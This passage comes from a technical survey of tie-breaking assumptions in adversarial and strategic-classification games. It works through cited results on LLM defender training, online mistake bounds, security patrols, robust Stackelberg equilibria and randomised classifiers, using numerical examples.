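Paulus and colleagues use this uniqueness to argue that the game has a single Nash equilibrium. They assume the defender can choose its response to each prompt separately. The defender then learns the best response to every prompt that has some chance of appearing, however rare, so the variety of prompts makes no difference. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts and trains on a limited sample. It may see too little of a rare attack to learn from it, or it may generalise from common attacks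 to rare ones. We can't tell from the equilibrium result which effect is stronger.

They trained defenders with 7 and 8 billion parameters and report the best results to date on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, along with greater robustness to adaptive attacks than earlier defended models. But their method differs from earlier ones in several ways, including the rewards, the separate attacker model and the use of comparisons between responses instead of scores, so the results don't show that more varied attacks caused the improvement. To measure the effect of variety alone, researchers could train two copies of a model on equal numbers of equally successful prompts, one set varied and the other from an attacker that uses only a few patterns. They could then train a new attacker against each copy and compare how often it succeeds.

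## Which tie-breaking rules do published guarantees assume?

A training program can try several attacks, but a theorem has to specify which of the attacker's best responses it covers. Many theorems that do so come from strategic classification, where an applicant choosing between equally good responses has no particular reason to help or harm the learner. Researchers in this field mostly choose the tie-breaking rule that makes their model easy to analyse, and some of their rules contradict each other.

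### Opposite rules for the same tie

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) assumes that a tied applicant prefers to be accepted, and that she stays put if moving wouldn't improve the decision. In the paper's basic model, acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility and each permitted change subtracts 1. An applicant who makes a change to get accepted therefore ends up no better off than if she had done nothing, so all manipulation happens at a tie. Because tied applicants prefer acceptance, the learner wrongly rejects a qualified applicant if it accepts none of the options within her reach, and wrongly accepts an unqualified one if it accepts any of them.

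This tie comes from using a round number for the cost of each change. If each change cost 0.9, applicants would strictly prefer making one change to making none and would still refuse to make two, so the same formula would hold without a tie-breaking rule.

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume the opposite, that a tied applicant takes the option with the lowest cost. Their applicants don't know the classifier, so they use their beliefs about it to maximise the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change. When two options tie, the one with the better chance of acceptance must also have the higher cost, so the two rules select different options whenever the costs differ. Cohen and colleagues need a single response from each applicant because they define the learner's accuracy as the share of applicants classified correctly after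 responding.

A change to their first example shows how much accuracy can depend on the rule. In the example, two thirds of the applicants are qualified, and the learner accepts exactly the features that these applicants have. The others can copy those features at a cost of 3/4. If they know the classifier, they copy them, and the learner's accuracy is 2/3. If copying instead costs exactly 1, the unqualified applicants face a tie. Under the cheapest-change rule they stay put, and the accuracy is 1. Under the rule of Ahmadi and colleagues they still copy the features, and the accuracy remains 2/3. The cheapest-change rule can also hurt the learner, because a qualified applicant who stays put at such a tie is wrongly rejected.

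### A fixed order of features

Other papers need a rule for ties between features. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, study people who face a series of tests, such as two midterms and a final exam. Each test can promote them, demote them or leave them at the same level. They can improve their skills or, at lower cost, game the test. If several features add the same number of points per unit of cost, a person puts all her effort into the one with the lowest index at every level. This rule lets Huang and colleagues follow a single score over time instead of a list of features.

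The order of the features doesn't affect scores in this model. Every tied way of allocating effort leads to the same score, and all skills fade at the same rate, so later scores don't depend on the choice either. If coursework faded more slowly than interview skills, the choice would affect the next test. Improving and gaming can't tie, because gaming a feature always takes less effort than improving it.

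Huang and colleagues also assume that a person who is indifferent between two amounts of effort chooses the larger. This can change the outcome, because the smaller effort may be just enough to keep her current level, while the larger is an attempt at promotion.

Shrivastava and colleagues assume that a tied applicant changes the feature listed first, and they choose an order that favours the learner. They list the features by how much a unit of spending on each raises an applicant's real chance of success. In the earlier example, a tied applicant would choose coursework over interview coaching, so fewer acceptances would be mistakes.

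The rule is easier to defend as a description of what the learner can do than of how applicants choose. Real applicants may not know which feature helps them most, and a tied applicant in the model has no preference, but the learner can break the tie by giving coursework slightly more weight. Ties occur only at weights where two features have equal ratios, and with ten features there are at most 45 such pairs, whatever the data.

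### What the learner can't see

Most results on learning from a stream of applicants use the stay-put rule, and Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, show what happens without it. In each round, the learner publishes a classifier, one applicant changes her features, and the learner sees her new features and whether she was qualified. Some classifier on a known list would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it, but the learner doesn't know which one. The learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible over all rounds.

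A manipulation graph describes the permitted changes. Each node is a possible set of features, and an arrow from x to x′ means that an applicant who starts at x can present x′. Everyone can also stay where she is. Three numbers determine how hard the problem is:

- k_out is the largest number of nodes that any one applicant can present.
- k_in is the largest number of starting nodes from which applicants can reach the same node.
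- d is the Littlestone dimension of the list of classifiers, which is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case if nobody manipulates.

In this model, applicants can move along the arrows without penalty. Under the standard rule, an applicant who can't reach any accepted node stays where she is. Under arbitrary tie-breaking, she may move to any node she can reach.

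In a simple case, the graph is a star. Suppose that a lender knows that applicants with one of three credit histories will repay, but not which one, and that everyone else will default. An applicant with any of the three histories can acquire the same fourth history, the centre of the star, by opening a new card. The lender begins by rejecting everyone, including an applicant who would have repaid. If she keeps her original history, the lender sees it and learns from this one mistake which history predicts repayment. If she moves to the centre, the lender learns only that one of the three histories predicts repayment, which it already knew.

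The lender then has to find the answer by elimination. It can accept all three histories and drop each one when an applicant with that history defaults, which takes up to two mistakes. With ten histories, elimination takes up to nine mistakes, while an applicant who makes no change still reveals the answer after one mistake.

This tie passes the constancy test in any single round, because every action available to the applicant leads to the same decision. It still causes harm later, because the applicant's choice determines how much the learner finds out.

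### The number of mistakes

Manipulation slows learning even if applicants stay put when moving gains them nothing. Without manipulation, a learner can follow the majority of the classifiers that are still possible, and each mistake removes at least half of them. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the same method can fail in every round when applicants manipulate. Shao and colleagues report that, under the standard rule, the best deterministic learner makes on the order of k_out·d mistakes in the worst case.

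Shao and colleagues prove that when ties are broken arbitrarily and k_out is at least as large as k_in, there are graphs on which every deterministic learner makes at least on the order of k_in·k_out·d mistakes. The proof uses a star with a second layer, for example five branches around the centre with ten leaves on each. An applicant on a branch can move to the centre or to any of that branch's leaves, and an applicant at the centre can move to any branch. The correct classifier accepts a single leaf, so the qualified applicants are those who start on that leaf or on its branch.

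Under the standard rule, the learner can start by rejecting everyone. Its first mistake reveals the right branch, and it makes at most nine more before finding the leaf. If a rejected applicant may move to the centre, that first mistake no longer reveals the branch. Accepting the centre or a whole branch doesn't help, because an unqualified applicant at the centre is then accepted and the mistake reveals nothing new. The learner then has to rule out 49 wrong leaves out of 50, one at a time.

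Three separate copies of the graph have d = 3, with k_in roughly 5 and k_out roughly 10. The last row of the table shows the formulas evaluated at these round numbers, with constants omitted.

| | Mistakes if applicants stay put | Mistakes with arbitrary ties |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the graph | at most 10 | at least 49 |
| Three copies | at most 30 | at least 147 |
| Formula with k_in = 5, k_out = 10, d = 3 | 30 | 150 |

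### An algorithm for arbitrary ties

Shao and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches their lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. It keeps a weighted collection of ordinary learning programs, called experts. It accepts a node if the experts that would accept it hold at least 1/(2(k_out + 1)(k_in + 1)) of the total weight. With k_in = 5 and k_out = 10, the algorithm rejects a node only if those experts hold less than 1/132 of the weight.

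If the algorithm accepts an unqualified applicant, it corrects the experts that would have accepted her node and halves their weights. Rejecting a qualified applicant is harder to learn from, because she may have moved. The algorithm lists every node she could have started from, and then every node she could have presented from any of these. The second list has at most k_in·k_out nodes, or 50 here, and the correct classifier must accept at least one of them.

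An expert that rejects them all is therefore wrong, but the algorithm can't determine which node the expert should have accepted. It replaces the expert with one copy for each node, changes each copy to accept its own node, and divides half of the expert's weight among the copies. One of the copies now accepts the correct node. Under the standard rule, the algorithm could identify the starting node and would need only k_out copies.

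The mistake bound follows from comparing two weights. In the example, every mistake by the algorithm removes at least 1/264 of the total weight. The expert that has always learned the right lesson makes at most d = 3 mistakes, and each of them divides its weight by at most 132. Its weight can't exceed the total, so the number of mistakes N satisfies

(1 − 1/264)^N ≥ (1/132)³,

which gives N ≤ 264 × 3 × ln 132, or about 3,870. The lower bound for the same numbers is about 150. "Matching" therefore describes how the bounds grow, and the algorithm's guarantee for a problem of this size is weak.

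The guarantee holds even if applicants break every tie in the way that causes the most mistakes. Shao and colleagues point out that this still differs from adversarial perturbation, because an applicant chooses only among the options that are best for her. A qualified applicant will go to an accepted node if she can reach one, whereas an attacker who only wanted to raise the learner's loss would move her to a rejected node, and even the correct classifier would make mistakes.

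### When applicants can't see the classifier

The factor k_in depends on moves being free. If every move cost a little, an applicant who knew she couldn't be accepted would strictly prefer to stay put, and the learner would see where she started. In Ahmadi and colleagues' model with a cost of 1 per change, the stay-put rule is therefore redundant.

Shao and colleagues are interested in arbitrary ties because decision-makers often keep their classifiers secret. Applicants must therefore rely on past decisions, such as last year's cutoff scores. In the model, applicants respond to a weighted average of all earlier classifiers, in which each round counts γ times as much as the one after it.

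If γ = 0.9 and the learner has used the same classifier for 11 rounds, that classifier makes up at least 68% of the average, so every node it accepts has an average of at least 0.68 and every node it rejects has an average of at most 0.32. An applicant who can reach an accepted node will therefore go to one. If she can't, she goes to the rejected node with the highest average under the older classifiers, which may be the centre of the star. She is following a strict preference based on old information, although her choice looks like an arbitrary one among tied options.

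A small cost of moving helps less here. If the cost is 1% of the value of acceptance, the learner has to keep the same classifier for 44 rounds before old classifiers can no longer give a rejected applicant a reason to move.

To handle secret classifiers, Shao and colleagues run their algorithm for arbitrary ties but update it less often. When γ = 0.9, they update it only after every 12th mistake, which multiplies the bound by 12. In general, the bound grows by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ). Secrecy can therefore work against the learner, since it lets applicants respond to outdated rules and hides where they started. Each of the two factors, 1/(1 − γ) and k_in, is unavoidable in some cases, but Shao and colleagues don't show that both are ever unavoidable in full at once. The factor 1/(1 − γ) doesn't depend on how ties are broken, so it remains under the standard rule.

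These bounds apply only to deterministic learners. If applicants break ties by the rule of Ahmadi and colleagues, a learner that draws its classifier at random and shows it to the applicant can bring its average number of extra mistakes per round, compared with the best fixed classifier, towards zero. How many more mistakes such a learner would make if applicants broke ties arbitrarily is an open question. The model of Jagadeesan and colleagues assumes independent errors, so it doesn't capture secrecy that leaves applicants relying on a shared memory of old classifiers, which can push their errors in the same direction.

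### Ties in the defender's favour

Security games use the optimistic rule as standard, which breaks ties in the defender's favour. Systems that scheduled checks at Los Angeles airport and assigned US air marshals to flights used it. Researchers chose it partly because the pessimistic problem may have no solution. They also argue that, as in the two-route example, the defender can steer the attacker with a very small change of strategy.

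For almost all choices of payoffs, the tie-breaking rule makes no difference to the leader's equilibrium payoff. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that the payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium form an interval, and that in these generic games the interval is a single number. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) also analyses the exceptional games.

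An example from Guo and colleagues shows how wide the interval can be in an exceptional game. A defender has one patrol for four targets, and it can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. For targets 1 to 4 respectively, the attacker gains 1, 2, 3 and 4 if an attack succeeds and loses 1, 2, 3 and 8 if it fails. The defender gains 1, 100, 2 and 30 from stopping an attack and loses 1, 0, 2 and 3 if it succeeds. The table shows the attacker's expected payoff from each target, depending on how often the patrol covers the first three.

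| Time spent on targets 1–3 | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Attacker chooses | Defender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −2.12 | 3 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 50 or 0 |
| 51% | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −1.88 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 65% | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.90 | −0.20 | 4 | 8.55 |

The optimistic defender splits the patrol's time equally and expects an attack on target 2, for a gain of 50. But it can't make the attacker choose that target. If it protects the first three targets slightly less, the attacker prefers target 3, and if it protects them slightly more, the attacker prefers target 1. Either way the defender gains almost nothing. The best outcome it can bring about is an attack on target 4, which gains it about 8.79 and requires spending just over 9/14 of the time on the first three targets.

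### When can the defender steer the attacker?

The defender in the example would need to lower the protection of target 2 and leave the others unchanged. Guo and colleagues prove that the optimistic solution is safe if a patrol may skip any target on its route and the target under attack already has some protection. The defender can then skip that target slightly more often, so the attacker strictly prefers it. A learner that can change each weight of a linear classifier separately has the same freedom when applicants are indifferent between features.

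Many defenders lack this freedom. An air marshal on a series of connecting flights can't skip the second one, and a guard who protects everything within a certain radius can't exclude one building inside it. In one family of games with n targets, Guo and colleagues show that the optimistic strategy guarantees a gain of only 1/(n − 1), or 0.01 with 101 targets, while another strategy guarantees 1/2.

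The defender can check in advance which targets it can steer the attacker towards. For each target, a linear program finds the strategy that maximizes the margin by which the attacker prefers that target to every other. In the example, the margins are 0.25 for target 1, 0 for target 2, 1 for target 3 and 5 for target 4. The defender can rely on steering the attacker to a target only if its margin is positive. If no two targets are identical for the attacker, the defender can drop those without a positive margin and solve the optimistic problem for the rest, which here gives the gain of 8.79. Among identical targets, it still has to assume that the attacker will choose the one that is worst for the defender. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the corrected solution took almost the same time to compute as the usual one.

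They also measured how often the usual, optimistic solution overstates what the defender can achieve, using 50 random games in each of ten settings with 400 to 800 targets and three or more patrols. In 18% to 38% of the games, the value claimed for the optimistic strategy was higher than the defender could bring about with a nearby strategy. In 4% to 14%, a different strategy had a better guarantee. Overstated values were therefore usually more common than bad choices of strategy, but someone who relied on an overstated value when deciding how many patrols to buy could still buy too few.

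These rates depend on how Guo and colleagues generated the payoffs. They drew whole numbers from 0 to 5 for rewards and from −5 to 0 for penalties, which makes exact coincidences common. The optimistic solution fails only if the attacker's preferred target has a margin of exactly zero. If payoffs varied continuously, a zero margin would have probability zero, because adding any small amount to the attacker's payoffs from that target would make its margin positive, and subtracting it would prevent the target from ever being a best response.

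Even so, the defender may not know whether the attacker's payoff for target 2 is slightly above or below the value that creates the tie. Suppose a successful attack on target 2 earns the attacker 2.01 instead of 2. Target 2 is then strictly best when the patrol splits its time equally, and the defender gains 50. If the attack earns 1.99, target 2 is never best, and the defender can again get at most about 8.79. Estimates of an attacker's payoffs are rarely accurate to within 0.01. Even at 2.01, target 2 is better than targets 1 and 3 by only 0.005, so the defender gains 50 only if the attacker notices that difference and acts on it.

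## What if the attacker is only nearly optimal?

Attackers can easily miss a difference as small as 0.005. Their search programs stop early, and they learn about a classifier from a limited number of attempts. The learner may also have misjudged how much effort each evasion takes. So attackers may use an evasion that is slightly worse for them than the one the learner expected. If that evasion does much more harm, a near-tie is as dangerous as an exact tie.

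### Evasions within a tolerance

Let φ(w) again be the attacker's lowest possible cost against w. The ε-best responses are the evasions that cost at most ε more than this:

S_ε(w) = { x′ ∈ A(x) : f(w, x′) ≤ φ(w) + ε }.

The ε-pessimistic loss is the learner's highest loss over this set, and the min-max loss is its highest loss over all permitted evasions. For every w,

optimistic loss ≤ loss under any tie-breaking rule ≤ pessimistic loss ≤ ε-pessimistic loss ≤ min-max loss.

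The first two inequalities hold because a tie-breaking rule picks a member of S(w), possibly at random, so the resulting loss lies between the lowest and the highest loss over S(w). The other two hold because every best response is also an ε-best response, every ε-best response is a permitted evasion, and adding members to a set can't lower the maximum over it. Because the ordering holds at every w, it also holds for the lowest loss the learner can achieve under each assumption.

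A tolerance can also cover errors in the learner's estimate of the attacker's cost. Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most η for each evasion. The attacker's true best response may look worse than it is by up to η, and another evasion may look better than it is by up to η. The true best response therefore has an estimated cost within 2η of the lowest estimated cost, so setting ε = 2η allows for the error. In the patrol example with four targets, a defender that knows the attacker's payoffs to within 0.01 needs a tolerance of 0.02, which reduces its guaranteed gain only from 8.79 to 8.74.

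### The price of caution on two routes

In the two-route example, an exactly optimal attacker takes route 1 as long as w is below 0.5, so the learner can bring its loss of 4 − 4w as close to 2 as it likes. Suppose instead that the attacker may take any route up to ε = 0.1 worse than the best. Route 1 costs the attacker w and route 2 costs 1 − w, so route 2 is an ε-best response whenever 1 − w ≤ w + 0.1, or w ≥ 0.45. The learner loses 5 on route 2, so it must keep w below 0.45, and it can bring its loss as close to 2.2 as it likes. Under the full min-max rule, the learner expects to lose 5 whatever it does, because that rule always permits route 2.

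| Tolerance ε | w must stay below | Loss just below that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.8 |
| 1 or more | no safe value | 5 |

If the attacker always finds the better route, a learner at w = 0.45 loses 0.16 more than one at w = 0.49. But at 0.49, route 2 is only 0.02 worse for the attacker. If the attacker takes it by mistake with probability p, the learner loses 2.04 + 2.96p on average. If the attacker makes no mistakes at 0.45, then w = 0.45 is the better choice once p exceeds about 5%. A tolerance of 0.9 is much harder to justify, since it nearly doubles the loss against an attacker that makes no mistakes.

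### Robust Stackelberg equilibria

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of commitment in games where each side has finitely many options and the leader may randomise. The paper defines a response as nearly optimal only if it is strictly less than ε worse than the best. Under this definition, route 2 stops being nearly optimal at exactly w = 0.45, so the learner can choose that value and lose 2.2.

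They prove that under the strict definition, a best commitment exists for every positive ε. A response strictly within the tolerance at some w stays within it if w changes by a small enough amount. The ε-pessimistic loss at w therefore can't jump above its values nearby, whereas the pessimistic loss does at w = 0.5.

Gan and colleagues also show that if ε is smaller than the inducibility gap Δ and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader's guaranteed payoff is at most ε/Δ below the optimistic value. The inducibility gap is the largest Δ such that, for every follower response, some commitment by the leader makes the follower prefer that response to any other by at least Δ. In the two-route example, Δ is 1, because the attacker prefers route 1 by 1 at w = 0 and route 2 by 1 at w = 1.

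In the proof, the leader achieves this by putting weight ε/Δ on the strategy that makes the desired response best by Δ, and the remaining weight on its optimistic strategy. In the example, mixing 90% of w = 0.5 with 10% of w = 0 gives w = 0.45, where route 1 is better by exactly 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 5, the bound allows an extra loss of 0.5, and the actual extra loss is 0.2.

The bound requires Δ to be positive. In the patrol example it isn't, because no strategy makes the attacker strictly prefer target 2, so even a tiny tolerance reduces the defender's value from 50 to about 8.79. The value can also drop suddenly if ε is larger than Δ, as it does on the two routes when the tolerance passes 1.

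A tolerance makes the leader's problem harder to solve. When the follower responds optimally, the leader can solve one linear program for each response it might induce. With a nearly optimal follower, the leader also has to decide which responses fall within the tolerance, and 20 responses form about a million possible sets. Gan and colleagues prove that with n responses, it is NP-hard even to get within 1/(2n) of the best guarantee.

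The approximation algorithm runs in less than exponential time as the game grows, but it can still be impractical. With 10 options for the leader, 20 for the follower and an accuracy of 0.1, it would start from nearly 10¹⁵ candidate strategies. When ε is small compared with Δ, the leader can avoid this work by using the simple mixture, which is already close to optimal.

The leader can also learn the payoffs from trials. If its estimates are accurate to within η, it can plan for a tolerance of ε + 2η, according to Gan and colleagues. In a game where one player has 10 options and the other has 20, their formula requires about 1,800 trials of each pair of moves, or 360,000 in total, for an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence. Each trial must also reveal the follower's payoff, which a simulation can provide but a spammer won't disclose.

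### People as attackers

An earlier algorithm, COBRA, combines a tolerance with a model of how people misjudge probabilities. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, base the model on psychological evidence that people with little information treat all possibilities as equally likely and are slow to give up this assumption. In their model, when the defender has n possible moves, the attacker believes that a move with true probability x has probability α/n + (1 − α)x.

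With α = 0.5 on the two routes, a weight of w = 0.45 looks like 0.475 to the attacker, so route 1's advantage seems to be 0.05 instead of 0.1. If the attacker also ignores differences smaller than 0.1, the learner has to lower w to 0.4, which gives a loss of 2.4.

Pita and colleagues tested their approach on 218 people, who played 2,960 games. In each game, the player chose one of eight doors to rob, and three pirates guarded the doors according to one of six strategies. The rewards and how much the player could observe beforehand varied between games. The version of COBRA with both a tolerance and the psychological model earned significantly more than existing methods. A strategy that is optimal against attackers who always choose optimally did worse than simple baselines in some cases.

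This is direct evidence that planning for exact responses can fail against people. It is less informative about attack software, which has different weaknesses. The gain also doesn't come from the tolerance alone, and Pita and colleagues suggest that the bias towards equal probabilities may be particularly important.

They also prove that a tolerance makes no difference in zero-sum games, where an attacker's mistake can only help the learner.

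A learner that faces several attackers may be unsure which equilibrium they will settle into, as well as how they will resolve near-ties. A single follower with several best responses might choose the one the leader prefers, since it loses nothing by doing so. But several followers may all be worse off in the equilibrium the leader prefers than in another one. The leader in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) therefore plans for the worst equilibrium.

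### Unknown costs

In strategic classification, applicants may respond optimally while the learner doesn't know what it costs them to change their features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a learner that must commit to one classifier without seeing how anyone responds. They prove that any error in the assumed costs can greatly reduce its accuracy. For any two different cost functions, some population can be classified perfectly under either one, but a classifier that is perfect under one can be wrong about half the applicants under the other.

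Suppose half the applicants are qualified and score 0.60, while the rest are unqualified and score 0.59. A learner that expects applicants to be willing to raise their scores by up to 0.20 sets the threshold at 0.80. If they are only willing to raise their scores by 0.19, it rejects every qualified applicant. Deliberately overestimating manipulation is therefore unsafe, because qualified applicants also have to manipulate their scores to reach a higher threshold.

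Few populations are this sensitive to small errors. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also give a formula for two normally distributed classes. If the average of each class is two standard deviations from the boundary, a learner that knows the costs classifies 97.7% of applicants correctly. If it misjudges by 0.1 standard deviations how far applicants can raise their scores, its accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. An error of one standard deviation lowers accuracy to 92.0%, and an error of two lowers it to 75.0%.

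Small errors in estimating costs can cause large errors of this kind when changes cost little. If acceptance is worth 1 and each standard deviation costs 0.5, applicants can gain up to two standard deviations. If each costs 0.25, they can gain up to four, so misjudging the cost by 0.25 is enough to lower accuracy to 75%.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that the learner specify a range of plausible costs and minimise its worst loss over them. With a linear classifier, the costs affect the loss only through the largest score increase that applicants consider worthwhile, so the learner can find the worst case by searching over a single number. A suitable penalty on the weights makes the problem convex. By Danskin's theorem, the learner can then train on any one of the costs that produce the worst loss.

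The gap between the learner's loss and the best achievable worst-case loss shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T training steps. But that best loss may be high. If applicants scoring 0.59 and 0.60 might gain anything from 0.19 to 0.21, every threshold misclassifies half of them for some gain in that range.

### How large should the tolerance be?

A larger tolerance can lead to a laxer classifier. In the example with the short text, the picture and the video, the pessimistic provider chooses the strict filter, with a loss of 5, over the lax one, with a loss of up to 10. With a tolerance of 1.5, the picture also counts as a possible response to the strict filter and would cause a loss of 13. The lax filter's loss is still at most 10, so the provider switches to it. If spammers in fact always use a best evasion and break ties against the provider, the switch raises its loss from 5 to 10.

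The right choice here depends on whether ε, measured in units of the spammer's cost, is above or below 1. The provider can't observe that cost, but a learner can calculate its planned loss for a range of tolerances. The loss on the two routes rises by 2 for each unit of ε, then jumps to 5 at ε = 1. Setting a tolerance beyond the jump is pointless because no choice of w then offers any protection.

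When the tolerance ε is exactly 0, COBRA goes back to the optimistic rule. If both routes always tie, a learner using COBRA plans for a loss of 0 when ε is 0, but a loss of 5 when ε is any positive number. The difference comes from the assumption about ties and has little to do with how accurate the attacker is.

### Randomised classifiers

The weight w on route 1 can also be the probability that the learner watches that route on a given day. If the attacker knows this probability but can't see which route the learner is watching, the learner can randomise to bring its loss close to 2, or to 2.2 with a tolerance of 0.1, compared with 4 or 5 if it always watches the same route.

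Learners can randomise classifiers in the same way, by training several and picking one at random for each input. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), the learner and the attacker simultaneously choose probability distributions over their moves, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

When the attacker randomises in an equilibrium, all the evasions it uses must be equally good, because it would stop using any that was worse than another. The defender's probabilities create this tie. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) finds that both sides can randomise in equilibrium only if the attack's success rate equals a break-even value. Suppose that attacking is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 80% of the time, and that attacks always succeed against an ordinary classifier but only half the time against a robust one. The defender then uses the ordinary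 classifier 60% of the time, which makes the success rate 80%.

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, by Roussillon and Loiseau, shows how a bank can limit fraud by flagging payments at random. Suppose a fraudster gains the amount A of a payment if it goes through and nothing if the bank flags it. The bank can cap the fraudster's average gain at G by flagging each payment with probability max(0, 1 − G/A). With G = €70, it flags payments of €140 half the time and payments of €700 nine times out of ten. The fraudster then gains €70 on average from any payment of €70 or more. The bank's average loss from the fraud is also €70, so it doesn't matter to the bank which of these amounts the fraudster chooses.

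Randomising caps the fraudster's gain as well as a fixed limit of €70 would, with fewer false alarms. The fixed limit would block every legitimate payment above €70, while the random rule lets half of the €140 payments through.

The best cap depends on how much false alarms cost. If blocking a legitimate payment costs a share ℓ of its amount and a share p of all payments are fraudulent, Roussillon and Loiseau's formulas imply that a fraction p/((1 − p)ℓ) of legitimate payments should exceed G. In their data on European card payments from 2013, 0.172% were fraudulent, so this fraction is 29% for ℓ = 0.006 and 2.3% for ℓ = 0.074. The bank flags a €700 payment with probability of about 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

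The method also covers a bank that doesn't know which of several types of fraudster it faces. It caps the average gain per attempt for each type, then flags each payment with the highest probability needed to meet all the caps. But the caps don't limit the total gain from repeated attempts. This fraudster loses nothing when caught, so ten attempts at €700 each would bring in a total of €700 on average.

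### Does randomising make image classifiers more robust?

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that a mixture of two classifiers can beat any single classifier if the attacker gains 1 for each error and loses a penalty λ for each input it changes. If the penalty is the same for every change, all successful alterations are equally good for the attacker. The learner adds a second classifier, trained to resist the alterations the attacker chose, and uses it with a probability below λ. An attack that fools only the second classifier then succeeds too rarely to justify the penalty, while attacks on the first succeed less often than before.

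This argument doesn't apply to an attacker who isn't penalized for changing the input, which is the usual assumption in tests on images. Pinot and colleagues still report a large improvement on CIFAR-10 in such a test. Under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier. On unaltered images, the mixture's accuracy was 80% and the single classifier's was 83%.

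The attack was probably not the strongest available. The mixture used its first classifier, which was also adversarially trained, 80% of the time. If that classifier is as robust as the one in the comparison, an attack aimed only at it would reduce its accuracy to 42%. Even if the second classifier then got every image right, the mixture's accuracy would be at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%, which is less than the reported 55%. Tests of randomised defences have overstated robustness before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an attack that accounted for the randomness bypassed a defence that randomly rescaled and padded images.

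*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) studies a zero-sum game in which both sides may randomise and the attacker can move points within a limit without penalty. In its example, one class lies at 0, the other is split equally between −1 and 1, and the attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier recognises the second class only on the left and another only on the right, and the attacker can make either one wrong every time. If the learner picks between them at random, the attacker can move a point at 0 left or right but can fool only one of the two, so the error rate falls to 75%.

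The attacker is indifferent between left and right, but it can't always choose the same side if the learner can respond. If it always moved these points to the right, the learner could use only the first classifier and reduce its error rate to 50%. The attacker prevents this by randomising between the two sides. However, a classifier that always answers with the class at 0 is wrong only 50% of the time whatever the attacker does. The example shows that randomising helps a learner restricted to those two classifiers, but not that it beats every fixed classifier.

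Meunier and colleagues prove that when both sides can randomise, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the same loss whether it moves before or after the attacker, so approximate equilibria always exist. They also show that an attacker who knows the learner's probabilities before moving gains nothing by randomising. The learner still has to keep the outcome of each draw secret. If the attacker in the two-route example could see which route the learner was watching, it would take the other, and a learner with w = 0.45 would lose 4.45 on average, more than the 4 it would lose by watching route 2 every day.
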